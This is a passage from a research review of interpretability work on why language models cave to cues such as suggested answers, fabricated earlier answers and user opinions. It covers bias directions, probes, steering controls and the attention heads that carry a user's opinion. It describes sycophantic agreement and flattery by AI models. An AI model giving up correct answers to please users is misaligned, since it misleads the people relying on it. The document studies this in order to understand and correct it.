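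The fault probably didn't distort Qwen's suggested-answer direction much. That direction has a cosine of 0.85 with Distractor Fact and 0.84 with Wrong Few-Shot, and the October researchers found no rows without the cue for either of those biases. A direction made up mostly of the wrong contrast would be unlikely to match them so closely. The evidence is weaker for Llama, whose suggested-answer direction has a cosine of only 0.56 with Distractor Fact and 0.10 with Wrong Few-Shot. The negative cosine in Llama therefore needs to be measured again on prompts that certainly contain the suggestion.

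### Predicting one bias with another's direction

Gupta and colleagues also tested how well the direction for one bias separates caving from resisting on prompts with a different bias, which cosines don't measure. The four clustered biases give 12 such combinations, since each direction is tested on the other three biases.

In Qwen, the four directions were almost interchangeable. Their AUROC averaged 0.79 on each other's prompts (range 0.74 to 0.85), compared with 0.82 when each predicted its own bias on new question sets. In Llama, the average fell from 0.71 for a bias's own direction to 0.55 for another's, and only 2 of the 12 combinations were clearly better than chance. These results match the cosines well. They also support the Qwen cluster with evidence beyond the cosines the researchers used to pick it, although the shared questions could inflate these scores too. The averages don't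 cover the earlier-answer cue, which lies outside the cluster.

The researchers also tested whether one general direction could predict caving for every bias. They computed a pooled direction from all biases except one and tested it on the one left out, this time making sure that no question appeared in both sets. In Llama and Qwen, the left-out bias's own direction predicted caving better than the pooled direction in every case. The pooled direction did better in Qwen than in Llama, as expected from the cosines.

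### Steering one bias with another's direction

Steering produced different results. The researchers took prompts on which one cue had switched the model to a wrong answer, subtracted the direction of another bias from the residual stream at the last token in every layer, and counted how many answers returned to the correct option.

| Direction subtracted | Llama: recovery | Qwen: recovery |
|---|---|---|
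| The bias's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another bias's, on average | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

A bias's own direction recovers the most answers in both models, and it was also the best for prediction. But another bias's direction recovers 75% as many answers in Llama and 72% as many in Qwen, or 74% and 63% after subtracting what a random direction recovers.

This is hard to reconcile with the cosines. Subtracting one direction changes the projection on another in proportion to their cosine. If recovery were proportional to that change, a direction taken from another bias should achieve around 7% of the full effect in Llama and 34% in Qwen, or somewhat more because averaged directions contain less noise. The typical cosine between bias directions is about five times as high in Qwen as in Llama, yet steering transfers at least as well in Llama.

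### Why steering can transfer when cosines are low

Two directions can be very different and still share the component that affects the answer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the cued letter's lead over the correct letter depends only on the first. The directions (0.61, 0.79) and (0.61, −0.79) both have a length of about 1, and their cosine is 0.61² − 0.79², or about −0.25, the same as for the two cues in Llama. Subtracting either direction lowers the first number by 0.61, so both reduce the lead equally, even though they change the second number in opposite ways.

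In the real experiment, the cued letter changes from question to question, so the shared part can't simply be a push against one letter. It would have to act earlier, on how strongly the cue affects the choice of a letter. In the October study, Gupta and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry much of the effect of both cues, which makes these heads a candidate for that earlier stage. Steering at the last token could change what they take from the prompt even when it follows the direction of a different bias, but nobody has yet checked whether it does.

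Studies of other behaviours have also found that different directions can have similar effects. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that a single direction is enough to control whether a model refuses harmful requests, but that several distinct directions work about equally well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed steering directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The directions differed, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The comparison is only partial, because both studies tested different directions for the same behaviour, whereas the bias experiments apply a direction from one bias to another.

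A direction that detects a behaviour can also have a low cosine with one that controls it. In the four models studied in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the cosine between the two kinds of direction was between 0.12 and 0.20, and it did not predict how easily a behaviour could be steered. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore measures the alignment of two directions separately from how steering along one affects the behaviour linked to the other.

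Some of the transfer may occur because strong steering crudely disrupts the cue's influence, an effect that many directions could reproduce. The researchers chose the steering strength that recovered the most answers, which was 0.5 for Llama. In a separate test, they looked for the strength with the highest recovery that still left at least 90% of correct answers intact. For Llama this was only 0.1, with a recovery of 7.4%. A strength of 0.5 must therefore have spoiled more than a tenth of the answers on which Llama had resisted the cue. Qwen's strength of 4 met the 90% condition, so this concern applies mainly to Llama.

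The random directions are too weak a control to show whether the transfer is specific to the biases, because a random vector mostly changes dimensions that the model hardly uses. A stricter control would shuffle the caved and resisted labels and compute a direction from the shuffled groups. This direction would reflect the variation in real activations without containing information about caving. If such directions recovered 15% of Llama's answers, most of the apparent transfer would be unrelated to the biases. A recovery rate of 1% would instead imply that the biases share something that cosine similarity doesn't measure.

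The evidence so far supports only a narrow claim, that the last-token activations separating caving from resisting differ from cue to cue, by an amount that depends on the model. The biases don't share a single direction, because the pooled direction is always worse than a bias's own, and noise explains little of the gap between the suggested-answer and earlier-answer directions. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that each bias has its own mechanism, since a direction found for one bias achieves much of what another bias's own direction does.

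It is not yet clear whether the difference between the suggested-answer and earlier-answer directions matters for steering. The recovery figures average over all pairs of biases, including similar ones such as Suggested Answer and Distractor Fact, and Gupta and colleagues give no separate figure for the pair with a cosine of −0.25. If Llama's earlier-answer direction corrects errors caused by suggestions about as well as the average borrowed direction does, the same correction would work for both cues even though their states differ. If it corrects few of those errors, or makes the model give in to suggestions more often, the two cues would need separate corrections.

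## When a bias direction measures something else

Comparing the suggested-answer and earlier-answer directions only makes sense if each captures the bias it is named after. But a difference of means captures whatever distinguishes two groups of prompts, which may be their wording, their source or the letter the model is about to give. In several 2026 studies, a direction or probe looked convincing until a control revealed another possible explanation.

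### Probes that recognised the prompt

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of bias in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B: errors of judgement such as anchoring, sensitivity to the order of information, social stereotypes, and a preference for the first option in a list. The first probes they trained could tell biased prompts from neutral ones with over 99% accuracy. But only the neutral prompts began with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully and rely on objective facts, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that instruction. Accuracy was this high even in the earliest layer, where a model has hardly begun to process the text.

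Huang and colleagues then put guidance in both kinds of prompt, with one version encouraging the model to trust a rule of thumb and the other warning against it. The probes still averaged 97.8%, which they take as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves. This design rules out the possibility that the probes only detect whether an instruction is present, but they could still be distinguishing encouragement from a warning. Neither experiment sorted prompts by whether the model's answer was biased. Sorting them by whether the model gave in to the cue or resisted it avoids this problem, provided that every prompt contains the cue.

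A probe can also detect the source of the questions instead of the property it was meant to measure. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, which represented deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means inferring the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Another probe necessarily identified the dataset equally well, because each type came from a single dataset. When the researchers subtracted the part of the activations that they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

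The control used by Sahoo and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that the probe had detected only the format of the task. Each reasoning type has its own dataset, so subtracting everything the dataset predicts also removes any difference due to reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly. The experiment does show that 100% accuracy is no evidence that a model represents reasoning types when each type has its own dataset.

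A better design would use several datasets for each type and test the probe on a dataset not used to train it, as Gupta and colleagues did with their bias directions. Each of their comparisons used a single question set, so differences between sets could not affect those directions.

### Random directions that worked just as well

Huang and colleagues also steered their two models against each bias. They compared the learned directions with 100 random directions of the same length, using 50 test prompts per family. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of biased responses.

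| Family of bias | Llama: learned | Llama: random | Qwen: learned | Qwen: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −12.1 | −11.1 | −12.0 | −12.3 |
| Information processing | −11.6 | −8.7 | −11.7 | −10.0 |
| Social | −11.8 | −10.0 | −11.9 | −11.4 |
| Response | −13.0 | −14.5 | −12.0 | −12.2 |

None of the eight differences between the learned and random directions was statistically significant, and in three cases the random directions did slightly better. Directions perpendicular to the learned ones did not differ significantly from them either. A direction from one family also worked on the others, with an average reduction of 13 points, compared with 14 for a family's own direction (p = 0.61).

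If a direction represented one particular bias, steering along it should reduce that bias more than steering along an arbitrary direction or the directions for other biases. Neither was clearly the case. The results for the perpendicular directions are especially informative, because steering along them leaves the projection on the learned direction unchanged at the point of intervention. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on changing that projection.

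The steering probably disrupted the models in general. In an earlier, coarser sweep, accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, fell to zero at strengths of 1 and above, and the comparison with random directions used a strength of 1.5. Huang and colleagues argue that the learned directions keep a small, consistent advantage over random ones. There were so few test prompts that they could have missed a real advantage, but the average gap in the table is less than one point, which is weak evidence that the directions are specific to a bias.

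Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, obtained a more specific result with similar controls. They had language models grade answers and added irrelevant cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful. A direction taken from a different cue shifted the grades 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as a random direction did. The cue's own direction shifted them 2 to 2.5 times as much as the other cue's direction did. This suggests that the cues share part of their effect and that part is specific to each. In Gupta and colleagues' steering experiments, the three kinds of direction ranked in the same order, but the effect of another bias's direction was much closer to that of the bias's own.

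### Steering towards a letter

A direction can easily outperform random ones and still control something other than what its makers intended. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four models answer A if a described behaviour was taboo in its setting, B if it was normal or C if it was expected. They computed directions from one judgement to another, such as from taboo to expected, and subtracted the effect of random directions from their results. Steering multiplied the probability of the target judgement relative to the starting one by about 100, an increase of 4.63 on a logarithmic scale.

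But with these labels, a direction towards "expected" is also a direction towards C. To separate meaning from letter, Gao and colleagues kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a direction that acts on meaning should raise A relative to B, while one that acts on letters should still raise C relative to A.

| Meanings of A / B / C | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
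|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The shift towards the old letter was larger under all five new assignments, and under two of them the intended meaning became less likely. In a further test, the researchers also changed the labels to X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 and changed which line each option appeared on. The effect depended more on a label's place in its sequence than on its line in the prompt. A direction that favoured C also favoured Z and 3, though less strongly.

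Qwen2.5-7B was an exception in this further test, following the meaning more than the label. The combined results on another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, where the labels were bad, ok and good, also followed the meaning under all five reassignments.

Gao and colleagues split the direction into two parts, one within the few dimensions that most affect the scores of the answer letters and one containing the rest. The first part made up 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the second kept 1.0%. The effect almost disappeared when they computed the direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options.

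The choice of token position and text also matters for other behaviours. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tests three models on four kinds of task and finds that changing only the source of the activations substantially changes how well steering works.

The bias directions are computed at the last token, where an effect of the answer letter is most likely, but balancing the letters hardly changed how well the directions predicted caving. A stricter test would compute a direction from questions with options labelled A to D, then use it to steer the same model on questions with options labelled 1 to 4. If recovery fell sharply, the direction would depend on the labels.

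Results from multiple-choice answers may also not hold for free text. Gao and colleagues tested published sycophancy directions in two Llama 2 models. Steering towards sycophancy did not raise the multiple-choice score, which changed by −0.48, but it made open-ended replies more sycophantic, by 1.11 on a different scale.

### A lower bias score from fewer answers

A bias score can improve because a model answers fewer questions. BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, includes ambiguous questions for which the right answer is that the text doesn't say. Its score for these questions is

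s = a(2p − 1)

where a is the share of questions on which the model picks a person or group anyway, and p is the share of those picks that match the stereotype. A model with a = 0.9 and p = 0.7 scores 0.36. If it picks somebody only half as often, the score drops to 0.18, although its preference for the stereotype is as strong as before.

In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found a case of this when they steered Qwen2.5-7B. On questions about age, stereotyped answers fell from 50.9% to 43.0% of all questions. A random direction of the same length had no measurable effect, so the steering would have passed that control. But among the questions on which the model picked somebody, stereotyped answers rose from 51.5% to 55.2%. These figures imply that the model picked somebody on about 99% of questions before steering and 78% after.

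With the same settings, the ambiguous score fell in all 11 of BBQ's categories, but the score for questions with enough information to answer, which excludes "unknown" responses, fell in only eight. In a test on six categories, steering switched the answers to 20.8% of these answerable questions to "unknown", which is the wrong answer to them. The direction was also nearly perpendicular (mean cosine −0.016) to one that Li and colleagues derived from the option scores to change the preference itself.

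This problem does not always occur. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of steering left the ambiguous score unchanged but lowered the other score in all six categories tested, as a real change in preference would. The answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in only 17% of 99 configurations.

The single-letter tests of caving don't normally include "unknown" as an answer choice, but recovery has a similar weakness, since a direction could score well by making the model ignore users even when they are right.

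### Cosines inflated by a shared offset

The cosine can mislead as well. A language model's activations tend to share a large offset in one direction instead of spreading evenly around zero, which researchers call *anisotropy*. Suppose two unrelated texts have the activations (10, 2) and (10, −2). Their cosine is (100 − 4) / 104, or 0.92, almost entirely because of the shared 10. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), whose cosine is −1.

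The effect can be this strong in real models. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, studied questions that mix two languages. They warn that the average cosine between unrelated questions can be close to 1 in a model's lower layers. To correct for this, they measure the average cosine μ between random pairs of questions at each layer and convert a raw cosine s to

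s′ = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

With μ = 0.90, a raw cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5, and one of 0.90 becomes 0.

This correction changes only the cosine, whereas subtracting the mean activation changes the vectors themselves and so can also improve steering. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. The five words that best matched the average were the same for all three genres, and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average activation on general text, the best matches for fantasy were "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

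A difference of means already contains such a subtraction. Let b be the shared offset, and f(c) and f(r) what remains of the caved and resisted averages without it. Then

c − r = (b + f(c)) − (b + f(r)) = f(c) − f(r)

Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that steering methods based on opposite prompts benefit in the same way. The protection is partial, because the offset cancels completely only if it is equally large in both groups. For example, if b is (10, 0) and is 10% larger on the caved prompts for each of two biases, subtraction leaves an offset of (1, 0). If the remaining differences are (0, 1) for one bias and (0, −1) for the other, the directions before rescaling are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0, but without the leftover offset it would be −1.

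Researchers can remove the component along b from both directions and recalculate the cosine. Subtracting one overall mean from every activation would not help here, because the mean cancels in the difference.

### Directions from different models

A raw cosine between directions from two different models means very little, because the order and orientation of each model's coordinates are arbitrary, and training the models separately does nothing to align them. If we copy a model and swap the first and second numbers in every residual-stream vector, with matching swaps in the weights, the copy gives exactly the same answers. But a bias direction that was (1, 0) in the original is (0, 1) in the copy, so the cosine between them is 0.

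Huang and colleagues compared the bias directions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, whose vectors both have 8,192 dimensions, and found a mean cosine of 0.010. They conclude that each model represents the biases in its own way. But cosines between random directions in that many dimensions typically lie about 0.011 from zero, so one would expect this result even if both models represented the biases alike. They also found that steering reduced bias along similar curves in the two models (a correlation of 0.62) and suggest that the models share a functional organisation. That inference is also weak, because random directions reduced the bias about as much.

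To make directions from different models comparable, researchers can first align the models' activations. Procrustes alignment takes the activations X and Y of two models on the same texts and finds the rotation Q that makes XQ as close as possible to Y. The same rotation then carries a direction from the first model into the coordinates of the second. (Models with vectors of different lengths need an extra step to bring them to a common size.)

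After such an alignment, Xu and colleagues found cosines of 0.47 to 0.62 between the bias directions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Random pairs averaged around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.031. This doesn't show that the *CogBias* directions would also match after alignment, because the models and biases were different. Alignment can itself create similarity, since a rotation in thousands of dimensions has millions of adjustable values. Fitting the rotation on texts without the cues makes the test fairer.

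### Controls for shared and separate representations

The controls a study needs depend on its claim. Artefacts shared by two directions make them look more alike than they are, while noise and artefacts in only one of them usually make them look less alike.

| Claim | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Both directions contain a leftover offset | Remove the component along the mean activation and recalculate the cosine |
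| Shared | Activations vary mostly along a few dimensions | Compare the cosine with those of directions computed from shuffled caved and resisted labels |
| Shared | Both directions reflect the same hard questions or answer labels | Use different questions for each bias, and relabel the options |
| Shared | Any strong disturbance reduces both biases | Steer with random and shuffled-label directions of the same length, and check answers that were already right |
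| Separate | Each direction is too noisy | Compute each direction twice from separate prompts to find the highest cosine one could expect |
| Separate | The prompts differ in more than the cue | Keep the questions and layout the same, and check that every prompt contains its cue |
| Separate | The directions differ but have the same effect | Steer each bias with the other's direction, and see whether its own works better |
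| Separate, in two models | The models use different coordinates | Align the models on neutral texts first |

Two of these controls conflict, because one requires the same questions for both biases and the other requires different questions for each. A comparison of suggested and earlier answers should therefore include a version with each control.

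## Agreement with a user: separate directions and the heads that carry an opinion

Researchers have studied the internal effects of a user's opinion more closely than those of any other cue. Comparing the direction for a user's opinion with the direction for an earlier answer assumes that agreeing with a user is a single behaviour. Two studies split agreement into kinds and computed a direction for each. Three others looked for the attention heads through which a user's opinion affects the answer, and their results help explain how the same heads can produce different directions.

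### Agreeing wrongly, agreeing rightly and flattering

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviors. Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model also answers 5, although it answers 6 without a suggestion, that is *sycophantic agreement*. If the user says 6 and the model answers 6, that is *genuine agreement*. *Sycophantic praise* is an exaggerated compliment, such as calling the user brilliant, whatever the model answers. The users in these prompts introduce themselves as professors, so they can't deserve praise for a simple subtraction.

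The researchers built nine datasets of sums and simple facts, with about 3,900 to 8,000 examples each, and wrote replies of every kind for the questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples without a user's claim, and for which the right answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best. The direction for each behaviour is the difference between the mean for the replies that showed it and the mean for all the others.

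In Qwen3-30B, the main model studied, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every depth. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

To test whether the directions control separate behaviours, the researchers steered along each one, one layer at a time, while the model answered new questions. They pushed genuine agreement down instead of up because the unsteered model already agreed with every correct claim. The table gives the average change over the layers, in percentage points. The last column shows the change in whichever of the other two behaviours changed most.

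| Model | Behaviour steered | Its change | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
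| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering stayed selective after the researchers removed the components along the directions for the other two behaviours. The effects were much smaller on 2,451 harder prompts based on TruthfulQA, for which they did not check what the model could answer. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims on these prompts 49.8% of the time. Steering along the sycophantic direction raised this to 52.7%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 45.3%.

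### Do two directions mean two mechanisms?

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agreement have distinct representations. But the two kinds differ by definition in whether the answer is true, and this difference alone could produce their results. The following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose that a reply's activation is an average plus or minus a vector A, depending on whether the reply agrees with the user, and plus or minus a vector T, depending on whether it is true. If A and T are perpendicular and the four combinations are equally common, the difference of means gives

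sycophantic agreement: A − T

genuine agreement: A + T

up to a constant factor. The cosine between the two is

(‖A‖² − ‖T‖²) / (‖A‖² + ‖T‖²)

The cosine is close to 1 when T is much shorter than A, and it falls to 0 when the two are equally long. The measured cosines of 0.99 and 0.07 would require T to be about 7% and 93% as long as A, respectively. So the directions would diverge as measured if a general agreement signal were present from the early layers and a correctness signal joined it in the middle layers.

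The same two signals would also make the steering selective. Adding A − T pushes the model towards agreeing and towards a false answer. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes. The experiments therefore rule out a single agreement direction that runs through the whole network, but the model could still have a single agreement signal that combines with a separate truth signal. Steering along the sycophantic direction on questions without a user's claim would help to test this second possibility, because only the truth component should matter there.

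The position of the activations also limits any comparison with the bias directions. Gupta and colleagues took activations at the last token before the answer, whereas these come from the end of a finished reply, after the answer. In Llama-3.3-70B, directions from arithmetic and from general facts had a cosine similarity of 0.68 at the last token of the reply, but −0.12 two tokens earlier.

### Facts and opinions in two models

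*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) splits sycophantic agreement in another way. *Factual sycophancy* is when a model corrects a false claim but accepts it after the user objects. *Opinion sycophancy* is when it is first neutral on a matter of opinion, then endorses the user's view. The objection was one of ten short phrases, such as "That's not correct", so it contained no new argument.

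For each kind, the researchers generated 3,000 conversations up to the objection and had Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B write the next reply. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 88% of the labels. The final sets had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations per kind and model, with average length balanced between the two groups. The researchers trained a probe on each kind and tested each probe on both kinds. The table gives the AUROC.

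| Probe learned from | Tested on | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |

In Gemma, a probe for either factual or opinion sycophancy works nearly as well on the other kind, but in Llama it loses much of its accuracy. The difference-of-means directions for the two kinds have a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. When used for steering in Gemma, the opinion direction moved the rate of factual sycophancy by up to 64 percentage points, compared with 68 for the factual direction. In Llama, the factual direction moved opinion sycophancy by only 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion direction.

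A probe trained on a mixture of both kinds scored 0.92 on each of them in Llama, but this doesn't show that the kinds share a direction. If the factual replies differ along (1, 0) and the opinion replies along (0, 1), a probe along (1, 1) separates both, although the two differences are perpendicular. Testing whether a probe trained on one kind works on the other is therefore more informative.

The wording of the replies could explain much of the probes' success. A classifier that used only which words each reply contained scored 0.97 and 0.91 in Gemma and 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama. Sycophantic replies often contain stock phrases such as "You're absolutely right", and the activations come from the end of the reply, after those phrases. If Gemma apologises in the same words about facts and opinions while Llama varies its wording, probes would transfer better in Gemma regardless of the models'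 representations. Training the word-based classifier on one kind of reply and testing it on the other would show how much of the difference between the models comes from style. The steering results are harder to explain by wording, but a direction that makes a model open with "You're absolutely right" would also raise the sycophancy rate.

Even so, the results are further evidence that overlap between biases depends on the model. In July, Gupta and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.07 between different biases in the same version of Llama. Two groups, using different prompts and token positions, have now found that Llama's directions for related behaviours are largely separate. The evidence for Gemma is less consistent, since the two groups used different versions and Gupta and colleagues found only moderate cosines. The newer study also covers only two models, so we can't tell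 from it which feature of a model's size or training makes the difference.

### From a persuasive passage to a copied option

Directions describe the result of a computation, so researchers have to look at attention heads to see how a user's opinion affects that result. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) traces a path from the words of a persuasive passage to the model's answer. In its prompts, the user argues for a wrong option before listing the choices. In one example, the right answer is Ferdinand Magellan, but the user stresses Christopher Columbus's skill as a navigator. The system message tells the model to put accuracy before agreement.

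The researchers took 131 questions that all four of their models answered correctly and added nine appeals to the prompts for each question. They kept the cases where an appeal switched the answer to the option it favoured and the chosen option led by at least ten percentage points both with and without the appeal. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its value from the prompt without the appeal. A single head stood out in three of the models, and they picked two in Qwen. They call these *decision heads*. The middle columns give the rise in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

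| Model | Cases (questions) | Decision head replaced | Only its attention replaced | Next strongest head replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 277 (64) | 47 | 42 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 142 (40) | 66 | 57 | 12 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 483 (77) | 36 | 27 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 373 (62) | 36 and 28 | 28 and 20 | 22 |

Replacing only the attention gives the head its token weights from the prompt without the appeal but keeps the token content from the prompt with it. This restored most of the effect, so the appeal mainly changes which option the head attends to. The head then copies that option's identity to the final token. Its outputs form four clusters, one per option, and most of their variation lies in three dimensions. In Llama, replacing only this three-dimensional part raised the correct answer's probability by 50 percentage points, while replacing the rest changed it by less than half a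 point.

To find out what determines the head's attention, the researchers approximated it with one number per token. In simplified form, the attention that the final token pays to token j is proportional to

exp(s · f(j)), with f(j) = u · x(j)

Here x(j) is the residual stream at token j, u is a fixed direction the researchers fitted for each head, and s is a positive number that depends on the final token. They call f the option-routing feature. The option with the highest f gets the most attention.

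In the Moon question, suppose that s is 2 and that f is 2 for B (27 days) and 0.5 for D (49 days). If we ignore all other tokens, B gets 95% of the attention. If an appeal for D raises D's f to 2.5 while B's stays at 2, D gets 73% of the attention and the head copies D.

To test the feature, the researchers removed it from all tokens and then added a large value of it at one option, repeating this for each of the four options. If the intervention had no effect, the model would choose the targeted option 25% of the time on average. On new questions, Llama chose the targeted option 56% of the time, Gemma 76%, OLMo 88% and Qwen 90%. Intervening on random perpendicular directions instead left the rate at 25%.

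Finally, the researchers investigated how the appeal changes f. They replaced the favoured option's name in the appeal with a phrase such as "a person" and kept the versions that the model answered correctly. By comparing these prompts with the originals, they found attention heads in earlier layers that bring information from the appeal to the option tokens. Replacing the outputs of eight such heads with their values from the anonymised prompt closed between 26% and 63% of the gap in the correct answer's probability, depending on the model. These heads attend disproportionately to the favoured name. Holding the decision heads' attention fixed suppressed much of the earlier layers' effect, as expected if those layers act through the decision heads.

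Because the two prompts differ only in the name, this last experiment shows how naming an option affects the answer, but not whether the quality of the argument matters. Like a plain suggestion such as "I think the answer is D", the appeals name an option. The researchers chose the eight heads for their large effects, so the percentages probably overstate their influence. The whole path applies to multiple-choice questions, where the model has options to copy.

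### Heads that carry the opinion itself

Decision heads also copy when nobody offers an opinion, so their importance doesn't show that they handle opinions specifically. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used a control to separate copying from handling opinions. They made one prompt with a wrong suggestion and another with the letters of two options swapped, which might move the right answer from D to B. The model's answer changes from D to B in both cases, but only the first change comes from a user's suggestion.

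They drew on 2,476 science and medicine questions from MMLU and kept only those where the model answered correctly without a suggestion, still chose the right answer after every swap of letters or texts, and adopted at least one wrong suggestion. They then patched activations from the plain prompt into each of the other two prompts at the last token.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the whole residual stream began to reverse the effect of the suggestion at about layer 12, but reversed the effect of the letter swap only from layer 17 on. Some information about the user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before an answer does. The researchers accordingly divided the heads into two groups. *Answer retrieval heads*, in layer 17 and later, matter in both prompts, and their effects in the two prompts are strongly correlated (0.85). *Opinion heads*, in earlier layers, matter only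 when the prompt contains a suggestion.

A few opinion heads account for most of the effect in Llama. Replacing the outputs of the top four with their values from the plain prompt reduced the share of wrong, sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. More heads had to be replaced in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where replacing ten reduced the share to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively. Switching off single opinion heads in Llama raised accuracy on prompts with a suggestion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered it on plain prompts by at most 6 points.

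Such heads might do nothing more than copy a letter from the user's sentence. Chen and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- In trivia questions without options or letters, 8 of the 10 strongest heads in Llama were the same as before.
- The overlap was again 8 of 10 when the user described the answer without using any of its words. Instead of naming hydrogen, for instance, the user spoke of the lightest and most abundant element.
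- Researchers call heads *induction heads* if they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. None of the ten opinion heads in Llama met both standard criteria for this, and neither did any of the twenty that the researchers examined in each of the other models.
- When the researchers moved a head's output into the prompt for an unrelated trivia question, retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer much more probable there. Opinion heads had only about a fifth of this effect.

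The last result suggests that an opinion head supplies a reference, something like "the option this user prefers", which means little in a prompt without that option. A retrieval head, by contrast, supplies the answer itself. The remaining fifth may mean that opinion heads also carry some content.

Instruction tuning strengthens opinion heads that already exist after pretraining. Seven of the ten strongest in the instruction-tuned version of Llama were already among the top ten in the pretrained version. Instruction tuning more than doubled the effect of the tuned model's top ten, while the retrieval heads hardly changed.

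### Doubt without an alternative answer

A user can also cast doubt on an answer without offering another, for example by asking "Are you sure?" Llama changed its correct answer in 38.6% of such cases, Mistral in 10.7% and Gemma in 0.8%. Gemma had only 12 usable examples, too few to analyze its heads.

In Llama, only 4 of the 10 strongest heads for doubt were also among the 10 strongest when the user proposed a specific wrong answer in the second turn. Across all early heads, the correlation between these two cases was 0.27, compared with 0.73 between a suggestion in the first turn and one in the second, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain the difference. Some of the heads specific to doubt contain information about the model's original answer, and replacing their output with its value from before the user's objection makes the model more likely to keep that answer. Chen and colleagues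 infer that these heads suppress the original answer.

The model's first answer is already in the conversation when the user objects, so a head could pick it up from the text. The heads that seem to suppress a correct answer might therefore be responding to any answer the model has already given, whether it is correct or not. Running the same test on conversations in which the model's first answer was wrong would distinguish these two explanations and show whether the heads are related to the earlier-answer cue.

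### Before or after the options

Sun et al. and Chen et al. both report that the last stage begins at layer 17 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, when heads bring an option's identity to the final token. But Sun et al. report that the user's influence arrives at the option tokens, whereas Chen et al. report that it arrives at the final token.

The layout of the prompts may explain this, although neither study tested it. In the persuasion prompts, the appeal comes before the options, so it can alter their vectors. In the two-turn conversations, the user gives an opinion after the options, and later text can't affect their vectors. The opinion has to reach the final token without going through those vectors, but it can still change where that token attends, because attention depends on the vectors of both the attending token and the token it attends to. Placing the same sentence before the options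 in one prompt and after them in another would show whether the path changes.

A suggestion and a fabricated earlier answer may appear at different positions in the prompt, so their directions at the last token could differ because of position rather than who gave the answer.

### One set of heads, several directions

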